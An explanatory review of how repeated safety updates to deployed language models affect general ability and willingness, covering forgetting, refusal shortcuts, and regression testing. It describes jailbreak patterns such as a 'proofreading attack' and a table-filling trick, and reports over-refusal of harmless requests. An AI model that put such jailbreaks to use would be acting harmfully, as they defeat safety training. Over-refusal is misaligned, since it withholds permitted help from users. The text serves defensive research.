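# Continual safety updating of deployed language models: does training on new attacks erode general behaviour?

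## What is a continual safety update, and what can it damage?

Large language models generate text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Their behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set by training on text. Before releasing a model, developers also train it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. After release, people keep finding ways around that training, called attacks. A safety update changes a model already in use so that it resists newly found attacks. Continual safety updating means making such changes repeatedly as new attacks turn up.

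Nearly all requests to a deployed model are harmless, such as summarising a report or fixing a spreadsheet formula, and a safety update usually changes the same weights that produce the answers to them. Repeated updates could therefore erode general behaviour, meaning how well and how willingly the model answers these ordinary requests. Researchers have tested this mostly on open models, whose weights anyone can download, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and mostly over two or three rounds of updating. Leading commercial models are larger, and their developers may update them many more times.

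### One update cycle

Developers use safety updates to fix problems between major versions. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual pace of major releases at once or twice a year, so waiting for the next one would leave users with known safety gaps for months.

As an invented example, suppose a model refuses to explain how to start a car without its key. Somebody discovers that the model will help if the request looks like editing work. The user pastes in a badly spelled, half-finished guide to defeating a car's immobiliser and asks the model to correct the spelling and complete the missing steps, and it does. This "proofreading attack" is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.

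The developer may learn of the attack from a user's report or from red-teaming, in which staff or automated systems attack the model to find its weaknesses. Training on that one prompt might only teach the model to refuse its exact wording, so the developer generates variants that change the subject (a phishing email instead of a car) and the disguise (a translation to polish, a student's essay to complete). The developer runs them all to measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. The developer then sets some variants aside for testing and writes a safe answer to each of the rest, perhaps a short refusal with an offer to explain how to get a replacement key.

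Training on these pairs produces a new checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights. The developer tests it on the variants held back from training, and should also test it on older attacks and ordinary proofreading. If the results are good enough, the new checkpoint replaces the old one for every user. The cycle starts again when someone finds a new attack, such as putting the immobiliser guide into a table with empty cells and asking the model to fill them in.

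In practice, red-teaming and safety training typically alternate, according to *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a loop for the company's Atlas browser agent. (Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that a model reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's request.) There is also direct evidence that attacks change over time. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and Alrashed collected ten months of timestamped conversations between real users and language models. Detectors, separate programs that flag jailbreak attempts, did poorly on newer attacks when they were trained on data from earlier in the period. A detector is simpler than the model it guards, but both face the same changing attacks.

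### How the training works

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. At each step, the training program calculates which small change to the weights would most reduce the error on the current examples, then makes that change. Mou and colleagues list three common ways of fine-tuning for safety.

Refusal training is the simplest kind of safety update. It trains the model on harmful prompts paired with refusals or safe answers, raising the probability that the model produces those answers word for word. In the invented case, each example pairs a disguised request with the answer the developer wanted.

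Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the starting model. Arif and colleagues use DPO to train a small add-on and leave the model's own weights unchanged. They take the preferred answer from a safer model and the rejected answer from the model that needs fixing. They discard pairs in which the two answers are about equally risky or even the preferred answer is unsafe.

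In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from prewritten ones. A scoring system gives each answer a reward for safety, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

Any of the three can change all the weights or only a small addition to them. The most common addition is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA update of rank 16 to that matrix has only about 131,000 and can change it along at most 16 directions.

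### Forgetting

Researchers knew long before language models that training a neural network on something new can destroy what it learned earlier. They usually trace the discovery to McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990). French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes the best-known experiment. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one until it got all of them right, then trained it on the 17 that involve adding two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in models of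 human memory.

On French's account, the networks forget because one set of weights stores everything. This is also their strength, since it lets a network apply what it learned from one example to similar ones, but it means that adjusting the weights for the twos disturbs the answers to the ones. Systems that learn new material easily tend to lose old material, and protecting the old material slows learning. Psychologists and computer scientists call this the stability–plasticity problem. It has persisted since the small networks of the 1980s. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), modern deep networks still "almost completely lack" the ability to learn continually.

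The addition experiment probably overstates what a safety update would do to a language model. French also reports that McRae and Hetherington eliminated catastrophic interference in later learning by first training networks broadly on a structured subject, and language models have had a great deal of broad training. A failed test also doesn't always mean that the knowledge is gone. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, although later work found deeper losses as well.

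A familiar remedy is replay, which mixes earlier or general-purpose examples into the new training data. Safety updates that use replay still face the stability–plasticity problem. Mou and colleagues trained all the weights of two open models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers, plus between 4,000 and 20,000 general examples. Adding more general examples reduced the loss of general performance, but also reduced the gain in safety.

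### Three kinds of damage

The literature on language model safety uses much the same vocabulary for forgetting wherever it occurs, so this section distinguishes three cases.

Safety training can erode a model's general behaviour, a loss researchers often call an "alignment tax". In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the tax as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. They attribute part of it to gradient interference, in which a training step that improves safety also disturbs weights that other abilities rely on. The tax can affect some abilities more than others. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on safe answers, its score on a test of resistance to harmful requests rose from 44.8 to 90.5. Its score for following precise instructions fell from 64.3 to 57.3,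 while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university knowledge, fell only from 73.5 to 72.0.

A new safety update can also weaken an older one. In the invented case, the developer trains against the table trick, and the proofreading attack, fixed a month before, starts working again. An average over many attacks can hide this, since the overall success rate may fall while the rate for one old attack climbs. Successive rounds of refusal training may instead damage general capability and leave earlier refusals intact. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models trained to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions beyond their knowledge, one after the other. When the safety training came first, the models still refused harmful requests at a high rate at the end, but their general capability dropped substantially,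 whereas the reverse order preserved general capability.

Finally, ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety. When a company adapts a safe model to its own business with harmless data, the adapted model can answer harmful requests that the original refused. Most of the papers a newcomer is likely to find first with "continual" and "safety" in their titles or abstracts address only this problem. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model can learn a series of new tasks without losing its safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety as the old task and a customer's data as the new one. The loss of safety can be very large. In the experiments for *SafeAnchor* (2026), the safety score of the open model Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 91.4 to 24.9 after successive LoRA training on medicine,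 law, code, finance and science.

These results are weak evidence of what safety updates do to ordinary inputs, because ordinary fine-tuning shifts behaviour the opposite way, towards compliance. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) trained two open models on code, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. On average, the attack success rate rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B. Refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones fell from 72.4% to 12.3% for Llama and from 13.0% to 4.0% for Mistral. Mixing in a small set of replay examples, mostly harmful prompts paired with refusals, reduced Mistral's attack success rate to 1.0% but raised its refusals of the harmless look-alikes to 66.4%.

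### Lost ability and lost willingness

That last figure reflects a particular kind of loss in general behaviour. Mistral declined far more harmless requests, but it could still do the code, summary and science tasks, and its scores on them hardly differed between the training methods.

The invented update could fail in either way. The model might lose ability and miss spelling mistakes it used to catch. Or it might catch them as well as ever but refuse to proofread a locksmith's leaflet, or a recipe with a missing step, because the request looks like the attack. Refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one, is called over-refusal. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. They fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000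 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, and all three refused more than 20% of harmless look-alikes.

Such test prompts are borderline by design, so the refusal rate on everyday requests should be much lower, though it may not be zero. While training the smallest of their three models, Lu and colleagues tracked the probability that it would refuse to describe how a hurricane forms. This reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training, although the model's general ability held up. The result comes from one prompt and a model of 1.5 billion parameters, so it shows only that refusal can spread to a request this harmless.

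A model can also become more willing to answer harmless requests while its ability stays the same. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) removed the explicit statement of refusal from the safe answers in the training data. The models then refused fewer harmless requests, and their scores on six tests of core ability and four sets of jailbreaks showed no consistent change.

Some cases are harder to judge because refusals can look like lost knowledge. Mou and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on jailbreak prompts with safe answers, and its MMLU score fell from 54.5 to 9.3. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had lost all its knowledge but still picked a letter would score about 25. A score of 9 suggests that the model often gave no usable answer, and when the researchers read the outputs of models trained this way, they found frequent refusals of harmless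 instructions. The same model's coding score barely changed, from 68.6 to 66.3. Its mathematics score fell from 45.8 to 32.6, but without a count of refusals among the wrong answers, that drop could come from either refusals or lost knowledge.

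## Why would training on attacks change answers to ordinary requests?

Researchers have proposed three main ways that safety training could change answers to ordinary requests. The first is interference, where a training step that improves refusals also disturbs weights used for other tasks. The second is the refusal shortcut, where the model learns to refuse any request that looks like an attack, even if it is harmless. The third is apparent loss, where the model keeps an ability but stops showing it. A single update can involve all three.

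### Interference

A model's loss on a set of examples measures how badly it predicts the answers. The gradient of the loss has one number per weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step moves each weight slightly against the gradient to reduce the loss.

Sun and colleagues estimate the side effect of a safety step on other tasks with a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight slope over a small step. Take a reference set of ordinary examples, such as maths problems. Let g be the gradient of the model's loss on that set, and let Δθ be the change that a safety step makes to the weights. Then:

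change in reference loss ≈ g · Δθ

The dot is the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. Suppose a model has only two weights. Its reference gradient is (1, 0), so only the first weight affects the maths loss. Its safety gradient is (−0.6, 0.8), and the step size is 0.1. The step goes against the safety gradient, so the update is −0.1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.06, −0.08). The reference loss changes by 1 × 0.06 + 0 × (−0.08) = 0.06, so the model gets slightly worse at maths. The safety loss changes by −0.6 × 0.06 + 0.8 × (−0.08) = −0.1, so the model gets safer.

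Sharing weights does not always cause harm. If the first entry of the safety gradient had been 0.6, the same step would have lowered the maths loss by 0.06. If it had been zero, the maths loss would not have changed, to first order. In the original example, the first weight contributed only 0.036 of the 0.1 improvement in safety loss. Leaving that weight unchanged would keep the other 0.064 without raising the maths loss. Gradient projection methods, discussed in a later section, use this idea.

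When training data covers many tasks, later maths examples can correct a training step that hurt maths. A safety update without replay (mixing in earlier training data) lacks this correction. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) points out that the usual fine-tuning objective has no term for preserving unrelated abilities, so small increases in the loss on other tasks can build up over thousands of steps.

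The approximation describes one small step better than a whole training run, because the gradients change as the weights move. It also covers only the abilities that the reference set samples. Sun and colleagues list the choice of training data, poorly calibrated refusals, optimiser settings and the sensitivity of benchmarks as other causes of the alignment tax.

Interference alone should produce many small losses, since there is no obvious reason for a safety gradient to line up with one particular skill. However, *Spectral Unforgetting* tested 14 combinations of model and fine-tuning task, and in 13 of them the score on at least one benchmark collapsed. Training the open model Qwen3.5-4B on medicine, for example, improved its medical answers but drastically reduced its accuracy in mathematical reasoning. These were not safety updates, but they suggest that the damage can be concentrated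 in one ability.

### The refusal shortcut

The answers in a safety update are unusually alike because nearly all are refusals. Suppose the developer in the invented example trains the model only on disguised requests to proofread harmful guides. The rules "refuse when helping would cause harm" and "refuse when someone pastes in half-finished instructions" both fit every example. The second rule relies on surface features, which are easier to detect than intent, and no training example contradicts it.

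Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested whether models trained to refuse harmful prompts also learn to refuse the harmless wording in them. They used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each training prompt. A request for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open one and retrieve documents legally. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that almost never refused. After training only on harmful prompts with refusals, it refused 100% of the harmless versions, up from under 4%. It also refused 96% of the loosest paraphrases, such as a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office. When ordinary examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71% of the harmless versions, but only 45% of the loosest paraphrases. Refusals fell as requests became less similar to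 the training prompts, as one would expect if the harmless wording in those prompts had come to trigger refusal.

Any further fine-tuning might make a model more cautious, so measuring the effect of attack data requires a control. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers that the model itself had written, and gave a control model the same amount of training on ordinary prompts. The safety-trained model's refusal rate rose from 20–22% to 74–84% on harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks, such as long role-plays with an innocent request, and from 4.5% to 32–36% on plain harmless prompts. The control model's refusal rate rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points on the jailbreak-style prompts and 0.2 points on the plain ones. The safety data therefore caused most of the increase.

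Gupta and colleagues then added one harmless jailbreak-style prompt, with a helpful answer, for every harmful one. Refusals of harmless jailbreak-style prompts fell to 30–51%, still well above the starting rate, and the attack success rate on the main jailbreak test rose by 3 to 5 points. The added examples made the model rely less on role-play as a cue to refuse, but did not eliminate this shortcut.

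The formula for interference also helps explain why refusals spread to some prompts more than others. Training a model to refuse one prompt raises the probability that it will refuse another, roughly in proportion to how similar the two prompts' gradients are. Lu and colleagues compared 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts during safety training. The similarity between the harmful prompts and the look-alikes started high and stayed high, so ordinary refusal training did not separate them. When they first trained the model's intermediate layers to tell the two groups apart, later refusal training spread less to the look-alikes. On this view, the shortcut is a special case of interference in which training on one prompt disturbs the answer to a similar one.

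### The wording of refusals

The answers in the training data matter as well as the prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* splits a typical safe answer into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of the danger. Its experiments took models with no earlier instruction training and fine-tuned them on 256 harmful prompts and 1,024 general examples, changing only the form of the safe answers. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained on answers that opened with a stock refusal declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the version trained on explanations alone gave the steps.

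XSTest includes harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The explanation-only model complied with 71% of these prompts, while the model trained to begin safe answers with a stock refusal complied with 39%. Moving the refusal to the end of the answer raised compliance to 60%. When the researchers replaced the opening refusal with "Thank you for asking!", which has no bearing on safety, compliance was still only 44%. Most of the effect therefore came from beginning every safe answer with the same words, whatever they were. Training with 15 differently worded refusals instead of one gave 55% compliance.

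Another experiment tied the stock refusal sentence to particular words. For each of "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", the researchers trained a separate model whose safe answers included the sentence only when the prompt contained that word. Each model then complied less often with harmless prompts containing its own word. Compliance fell from 88% to 72% on "shoot" prompts and from 64% to 52% on "steal" prompts. Each word had only 50 test prompts, so the drop for "steal" is six answers. Compliance on "money" prompts fell in all five models, so the effect was not entirely specific to the trained word.

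### Refusal directions

Other researchers have looked at what happens inside language models. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The difference between the average activations for harmful prompts and the average for harmless ones is called a refusal direction. In many models, removing the part of the activations that lies along this direction makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

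Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this concentration to refusals that begin with the same word. At the model's last layer, the gradient for the first word of an answer has two parts. One depends on the model's current predictions, and the other is minus the vector for the correct word. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", as in "I'm sorry", the second part is the same for every refusal, so the training steps push the activations in the same direction.

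Labunets measures the concentration with stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions a set of vectors fills. For the first words of the training answers, it equals one divided by the share of the most common word. It is 1 if all refusals start with the same word and 16 if they start with 16 equally common words. In a controlled test, he trained versions of OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts, with refusals that had between one and 16 different first words. He compared the models once each refused at least 60% of the time. When the first words were more varied, the learned refusal spread over more directions, and removing a single direction suppressed fewer refusals.

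The result covers one small model, and Labunets was studying how easily an attacker who holds the weights could remove refusals. He did not test whether varied openings reduce over-refusal, but the experiment with 15 refusal sentences in *Refuse without Refusal* suggests that they do. Varied wording might therefore help with both problems, although neither work measured both in the same model.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several refusal directions, but pushing a model's activations harder along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at moderate strength and closed as the push grew stronger. Pushing activations is not the same as training, but this pattern is a reason to expect that an update that drives refusal rates very high will make the model somewhat worse at telling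 harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Apparent loss

Interference and the shortcut both change what the model has learned. A lower score may instead mean that the model still has an ability but no longer applies it to the task. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) calls this spurious forgetting and describes a way to detect it.

Researchers invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work, so that a model could not have learned these facts elsewhere. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about them. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its earlier training. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.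 It later rose to about 20%.

To test whether the model had lost the old facts, the researchers briefly retrained saved checkpoints from throughout this training on half of the old questions, then tested them on the other half. One invented person's birthday can't be worked out from another's, so the retraining could not teach the answers to the test questions. A model that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero. After retraining, checkpoints from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and those from the end of training scored 96%. The model had therefore kept almost all of the old facts, although it had appeared to forget 80–90% of them.

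The formal definition has two parts. A model's loss on the old task must rise sharply after new training, and further training on data that shares no knowledge with the old task must be able to return the loss to its original level. If the loss recovers only when the model is trained on the old answers again, the model may have relearned them.

In a safety version of the biography experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that presented it as an absolutely obedient assistant, and its resistance to a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten other harmful requests paired with refusals, and resistance returned to about 99%. Ten examples seem too few to teach safety from nothing, so the model had probably retained much of its earlier training. This evidence is weaker than in the biography experiment because ten refusals might also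 teach a model to refuse everything, and a score that counts only blocked attacks would be the same in either case.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how a model can stop recalling facts and later recall them again. They trained a small model on two groups of invented people, drawing each group's hometowns, employers and other details from a separate list of possible answers. They then trained it on new people whose details came only from the second group's list. The model's recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined, although no one from that group reappeared in training.

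The questions about all these people are phrased alike, so the model represents them similarly. Learning the new facts therefore moved the representations of the old facts too, all in the same direction, towards the second list of answers. The differences between the old facts' representations largely survived. But the model's normalisation layers rescale each representation to a fixed size, so a large common shift shrinks the part specific to each fact. This shrinking became a problem once the model had to give the right answer for each new person, and training then reversed much of the shift. When the researchers subtracted the common shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained, caused by small changes to individual facts that kept accumulating.

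OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, regained its recall of old facts by itself when the new facts were about invented people with random details, but not when they were about real products, whose type gives a clue to the manufacturer. With the products, the common shift kept helping the model guess the new answers, so training did not reverse it. Even then, removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored recall of most of the old facts.

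Refusal training resembles the case of the real products but is more extreme, because one kind of answer suits every harmful prompt. A general shift towards refusing would therefore keep lowering the safety loss. If the analogy holds, further training on refusals alone would not bring ordinary answers back, but adding harmless examples could. This remains a conjecture, because Palit and colleagues tested facts rather than refusals, and used only one pretrained model.

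Forgotten abilities may not be recoverable even when the damage has a common direction. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports attempts to undo forgetting by editing a model's weights after it had trained on a new domain. Across three settings, removing part of the shared change recovered at most 4.6% of what the model had forgotten. Removing all of it barely changed the forgetting and made the model worse at the new material. The paper's explanation is that the rest of the update had come to compensate for the shared change, so neither could be removed cleanly. Researchers also do not yet agree on which part of an update holds the damage. *Spectral Unforgetting* attributes the learning that developers want to a few strong directions in the update, but Palit and colleagues removed those directions to bring back old facts.

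### What each mechanism predicts

If interference is the cause, scores should fall slightly on many tests, including those unrelated to any attack, because the model attempts the tasks but makes more mistakes. If the model has learned a shortcut, it should refuse prompts that resemble the training attacks but answer normally whenever it does respond. If the loss is only apparent, a short period of retraining should restore even answers that were not in the retraining data.

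A broad enough shortcut can look like interference. Xue and colleagues trained their Llama 3 model on harmful prompts paired with refusals, plus about 22,000 general examples from a public dataset, and it then refused 96% of a set of school-level maths problems. Maths problems do not look like attacks, so if refusals had simply been counted as wrong answers, the result would have looked like interference. When the researchers replaced the general examples with 248 harmless prompts built from the harmful ones, the model refused only 1% of the maths problems. In the first run, the model could probably tell the general examples from the harmful ones by style alone.

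A developer whose updated model does worse at proofreading could therefore first count how many of the failures are refusals, then retrain a copy on a few proofreading examples and test it on others. This test is less conclusive than it was for invented birthdays, because proofreading is a general skill and practice on one text helps with the next. A model that recovers after ten examples probably never lost the skill, but one that needs ten thousand may have relearned it.

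## How can one tell whether general behaviour has been kept?

The developer in the invented example now has a checkpoint that resists the proofreading attack. Before releasing it, they need to run the same tests on the old and new versions to see what else changed. They also need to decide, before testing, how much loss to accept.

### The score table

Write a(t,k) for the score of version t on test k. Version 0 is the model as first released, version 1 is the model after one safety update, and so on. It helps to put every test on a scale from 0 to 100 on which higher is better. An attack success rate then becomes the share of attacks that fail, and an over-refusal rate becomes the share of harmless requests that get an answer. After two updates, the developer's table might look like this:

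| Version | Everyday proofreading | Harmless look-alikes answered | Proofreading attacks resisted | Table attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 90.0 | 95 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 (after the proofreading update) | 89.5 | 92 | 97 | 40 |
| 2 (after the table update) | 89.0 | 88 | 85 | 96 |

Three subtractions measure the damage:

loss since the last version = a(t−1,k) − a(t,k)

loss since the original = a(0,k) − a(t,k)

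forgetting of an earlier fix = a(j,k) − a(t,k), where j is the update that fixed the attack in test k

Version 2 scored half a point lower than version 1 on everyday proofreading and a full point lower than the original. On harmless look-alikes, it scored 4 points lower than version 1 and 7 points lower than the original. Its score on the proofreading fix fell from 97 in version 1 to 85. A comparison with the original alone would not show this drop, because the original scored 20.

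Sun and colleagues define the alignment tax as the drop in performance on general tests since the original model. Retention can also be expressed as a ratio. Version 2, for example, answers 88 of every 95 look-alikes that the original answered, or about 93%. Alssum and colleagues, who study the opposite problem of customers' data eroding safety, state the aim in terms of training loss, which should be about the same on the old task after the new training as it was before.

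The developer should also save the answers behind each score, so that it can count how many failures were refusals and see which prompts' results changed.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose the release rule allows no score to fall by more than 1 point from the current version. Monthly updates that each lower a score by half a point all pass, and after a year that score is 6 points lower. If the rule also limits the total drop from the original version to 1 point, the third update fails, because it brings the total drop to 1.5 points.

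Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last approved one, standards can slip a little with every approval. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this for diagnostic software that a manufacturer keeps modifying. They scored each version on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A new version was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

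In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures swapped roles each time. Both measures therefore fell 1.25 points over every two updates. A rule that compared each proposal only with the latest approved version let both measures fall well below where they started.

Comparing new versions only with the original fails in a different way. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. The rule that compared versions only with the original did about as badly as approving everything, because the software had improved so much that a version could get much worse and still beat the original.

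Feng and colleagues' stricter policy requires each new version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. It also limits how often bad updates pass by chance, since each round of testing gives them another opportunity. They concede that this policy can be too strict when occasional drops are tolerable. Their alternative uses a benchmark version that is replaced only when a new version proves better.

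These simulations used classifiers with two scores and a stable patient population, whereas a language model has many more scores to track. Small losses still add up in the same way, and the same definition of an acceptable change applies. After a safety update, the model should be clearly better on the new attack and at most slightly worse on everything else.

Developers of simpler systems already automate such rules. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that runs successive versions of a text classifier on a fixed test set and compares the changes with preset thresholds. Across three updates, the tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

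### What the tests should cover

The columns of the table need to cover both general behaviour and safety, and each kind of test has blind spots.

| What to test | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, multiple choice | Whether the model can recall a fact without seeing options |
| Mathematics | GSM8K, school word problems | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right number; harder problems |
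| Code | HumanEval, which runs the programs | Large programs and clear explanations |
| Instruction following | IFEval, with checkable instructions such as a word limit | Whether the content is any good |
| Open-ended answers | Another model or a person compares two answers | Changes the judge does not notice |
| Over-refusal | XSTest, OR-Bench, OverBench | Refusals of everyday requests |
| Earlier attacks | Saved variants of each fixed attack | New disguises for the same request |
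| Unseen attacks | Attack types kept out of training | Methods nobody has tried yet |
| Changed answers | Share of prompts with a different outcome | Whether the change is for the better |

Two tests of the same ability can give different results. After refusal training, Sun and colleagues' Qwen model scored only 1.5 points lower on MMLU. On SimpleQA, which has short factual questions without answer options, its score fell by about three quarters, from 3.33% to 0.79%. Declining to answer does not count as correct on SimpleQA, so the model may have lost facts or become less willing to state them.

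**Over-refusal.** XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so each one changes the refusal rate by 0.4 percentage points. Ordinary benchmarks are a poor substitute because they can miss over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two existing jailbreak defences, and both refused fewer than 1% of questions on standard tests of science, mathematics and code. On XSTest, the undefended model already refused about 12% of the harmless prompts, and the defences raised that rate by 8 and 16 percentage points.

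XSTest also includes 200 prompts that a model should refuse, so a score labelled only "XSTest" could cover either set of prompts. Sun and colleagues list XSTest among their safety tests, where their Qwen model's score rose from 65.5 to 87.0 after refusal training. If that score counts refusals of the unsafe prompts, it does not measure over-refusal.

Safety scores cannot replace over-refusal scores either. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models on OR-Bench, a larger set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and had almost no correlation with how often the models complied with harmful requests (r = −0.03). Llama-3-8B, for example, declined to create a website because it would feature "debatable content". Some models rarely complied with harmful requests but refused many harmless ones, while others showed the opposite pattern.

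Static test sets also become less useful as developers train against them. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) responds with OverBench, 450,000 prompts generated to be difficult for particular models. OverBench does not test whether models refuse requests they should refuse, so a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Prompts generated for one version also bias comparisons with the next. If a developer selects prompts because the old version refuses them, the new version cannot look worse, even if it refuses many requests that the old version answered. A fair test set would include prompts chosen without using either version.

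*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed test suite of important tasks and past failures, which a company reruns whenever the model or its prompt templates change. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding a fresh set drawn from different kinds of requests. The fixed suite allows versions to be compared, and the fresh set shows whether the model has learned only the suite. For attacks, the fresh set should include types absent from training and preferably attacks adapted to the updated model, as in Google's tests of Gemini.

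**Changed answers.** *RADE* also defines a measure of drift, the probability that two consecutive versions produce different kinds of outcome for the same request, such as one answering and the other declining. It needs no answer key, so a developer can run it on ordinary prompts. It misses changes in content when the kind of outcome stays the same. If the old version fixed eight spelling mistakes in a leaflet and the new one fixes five, both have answered, so the measured drift is zero.

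Where the right answers are known, the developer can look for negative flips, which are prompts that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old version solves 3,120 of 3,900 problems (80%) and the new one solves 3,081 (79%). The net loss of 39 could come from 117 negative flips, offset by 78 problems that only the new version solves. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which introduced the measure for image classifiers, divides the flips by all the test items, giving 3.0% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the items that the old version got right, giving 3.75%, so readers need to check which rate a paper reports.

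Negative flips matter to a business that depends on particular tasks, even if the average improves. *MUSCLE* (2024) found them in many cases where one language model replaced another, and found more when the overall improvement was smaller. Replacing the whole model changes far more than a typical safety update does.

A finer measure compares the probabilities that the old and new versions of the model assign to each possible next token. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over tokens of p × ln(p/q), where p is the old probability and q the new one. It is zero when the two versions assign the same probabilities, and it can detect small changes before they alter any answer.

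However, the size of the divergence does not reliably show how harmful a change is. Suppose the old version opens an answer with "Here" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time, and the new version reverses these rates. The divergence is 0.08, although nothing important has changed. If the chance of opening with a refusal instead rises from 1% to 5%, the divergence is only 0.02, although the model refuses five times as often.

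Sheng and Lu tested whether such measures could identify which answers would turn wrong after an update. They compared successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Measures based on the two versions' probabilities helped most often on hard mathematics and code, while the new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions. No measure worked for every task and every update. Divergence is therefore useful for finding prompts worth checking, but a low average divergence is weak evidence that behaviour has been kept.

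### How many prompts a test needs

Two versions of a model will rarely score exactly the same, even if neither is better. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, had each of his models answer the same questions twice, which he calls a null test. Both sets of answers came from identical weights, so the true difference was zero, but on one set of 180 questions the scores typically differed by about 3 points. A developer could easily mistake a drop of that size after an update for damage.

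Two choices determine how many prompts a test needs to tell a real drop from noise. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a drop that is real, usually 80%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that simplifies to:

number of prompts = 7.85 × V ÷ δ²

Here δ is the drop to detect, V is the variance of the difference between the two versions on one prompt, and 7.85 is the constant for the usual significance level and power. Because δ is squared, detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many prompts.

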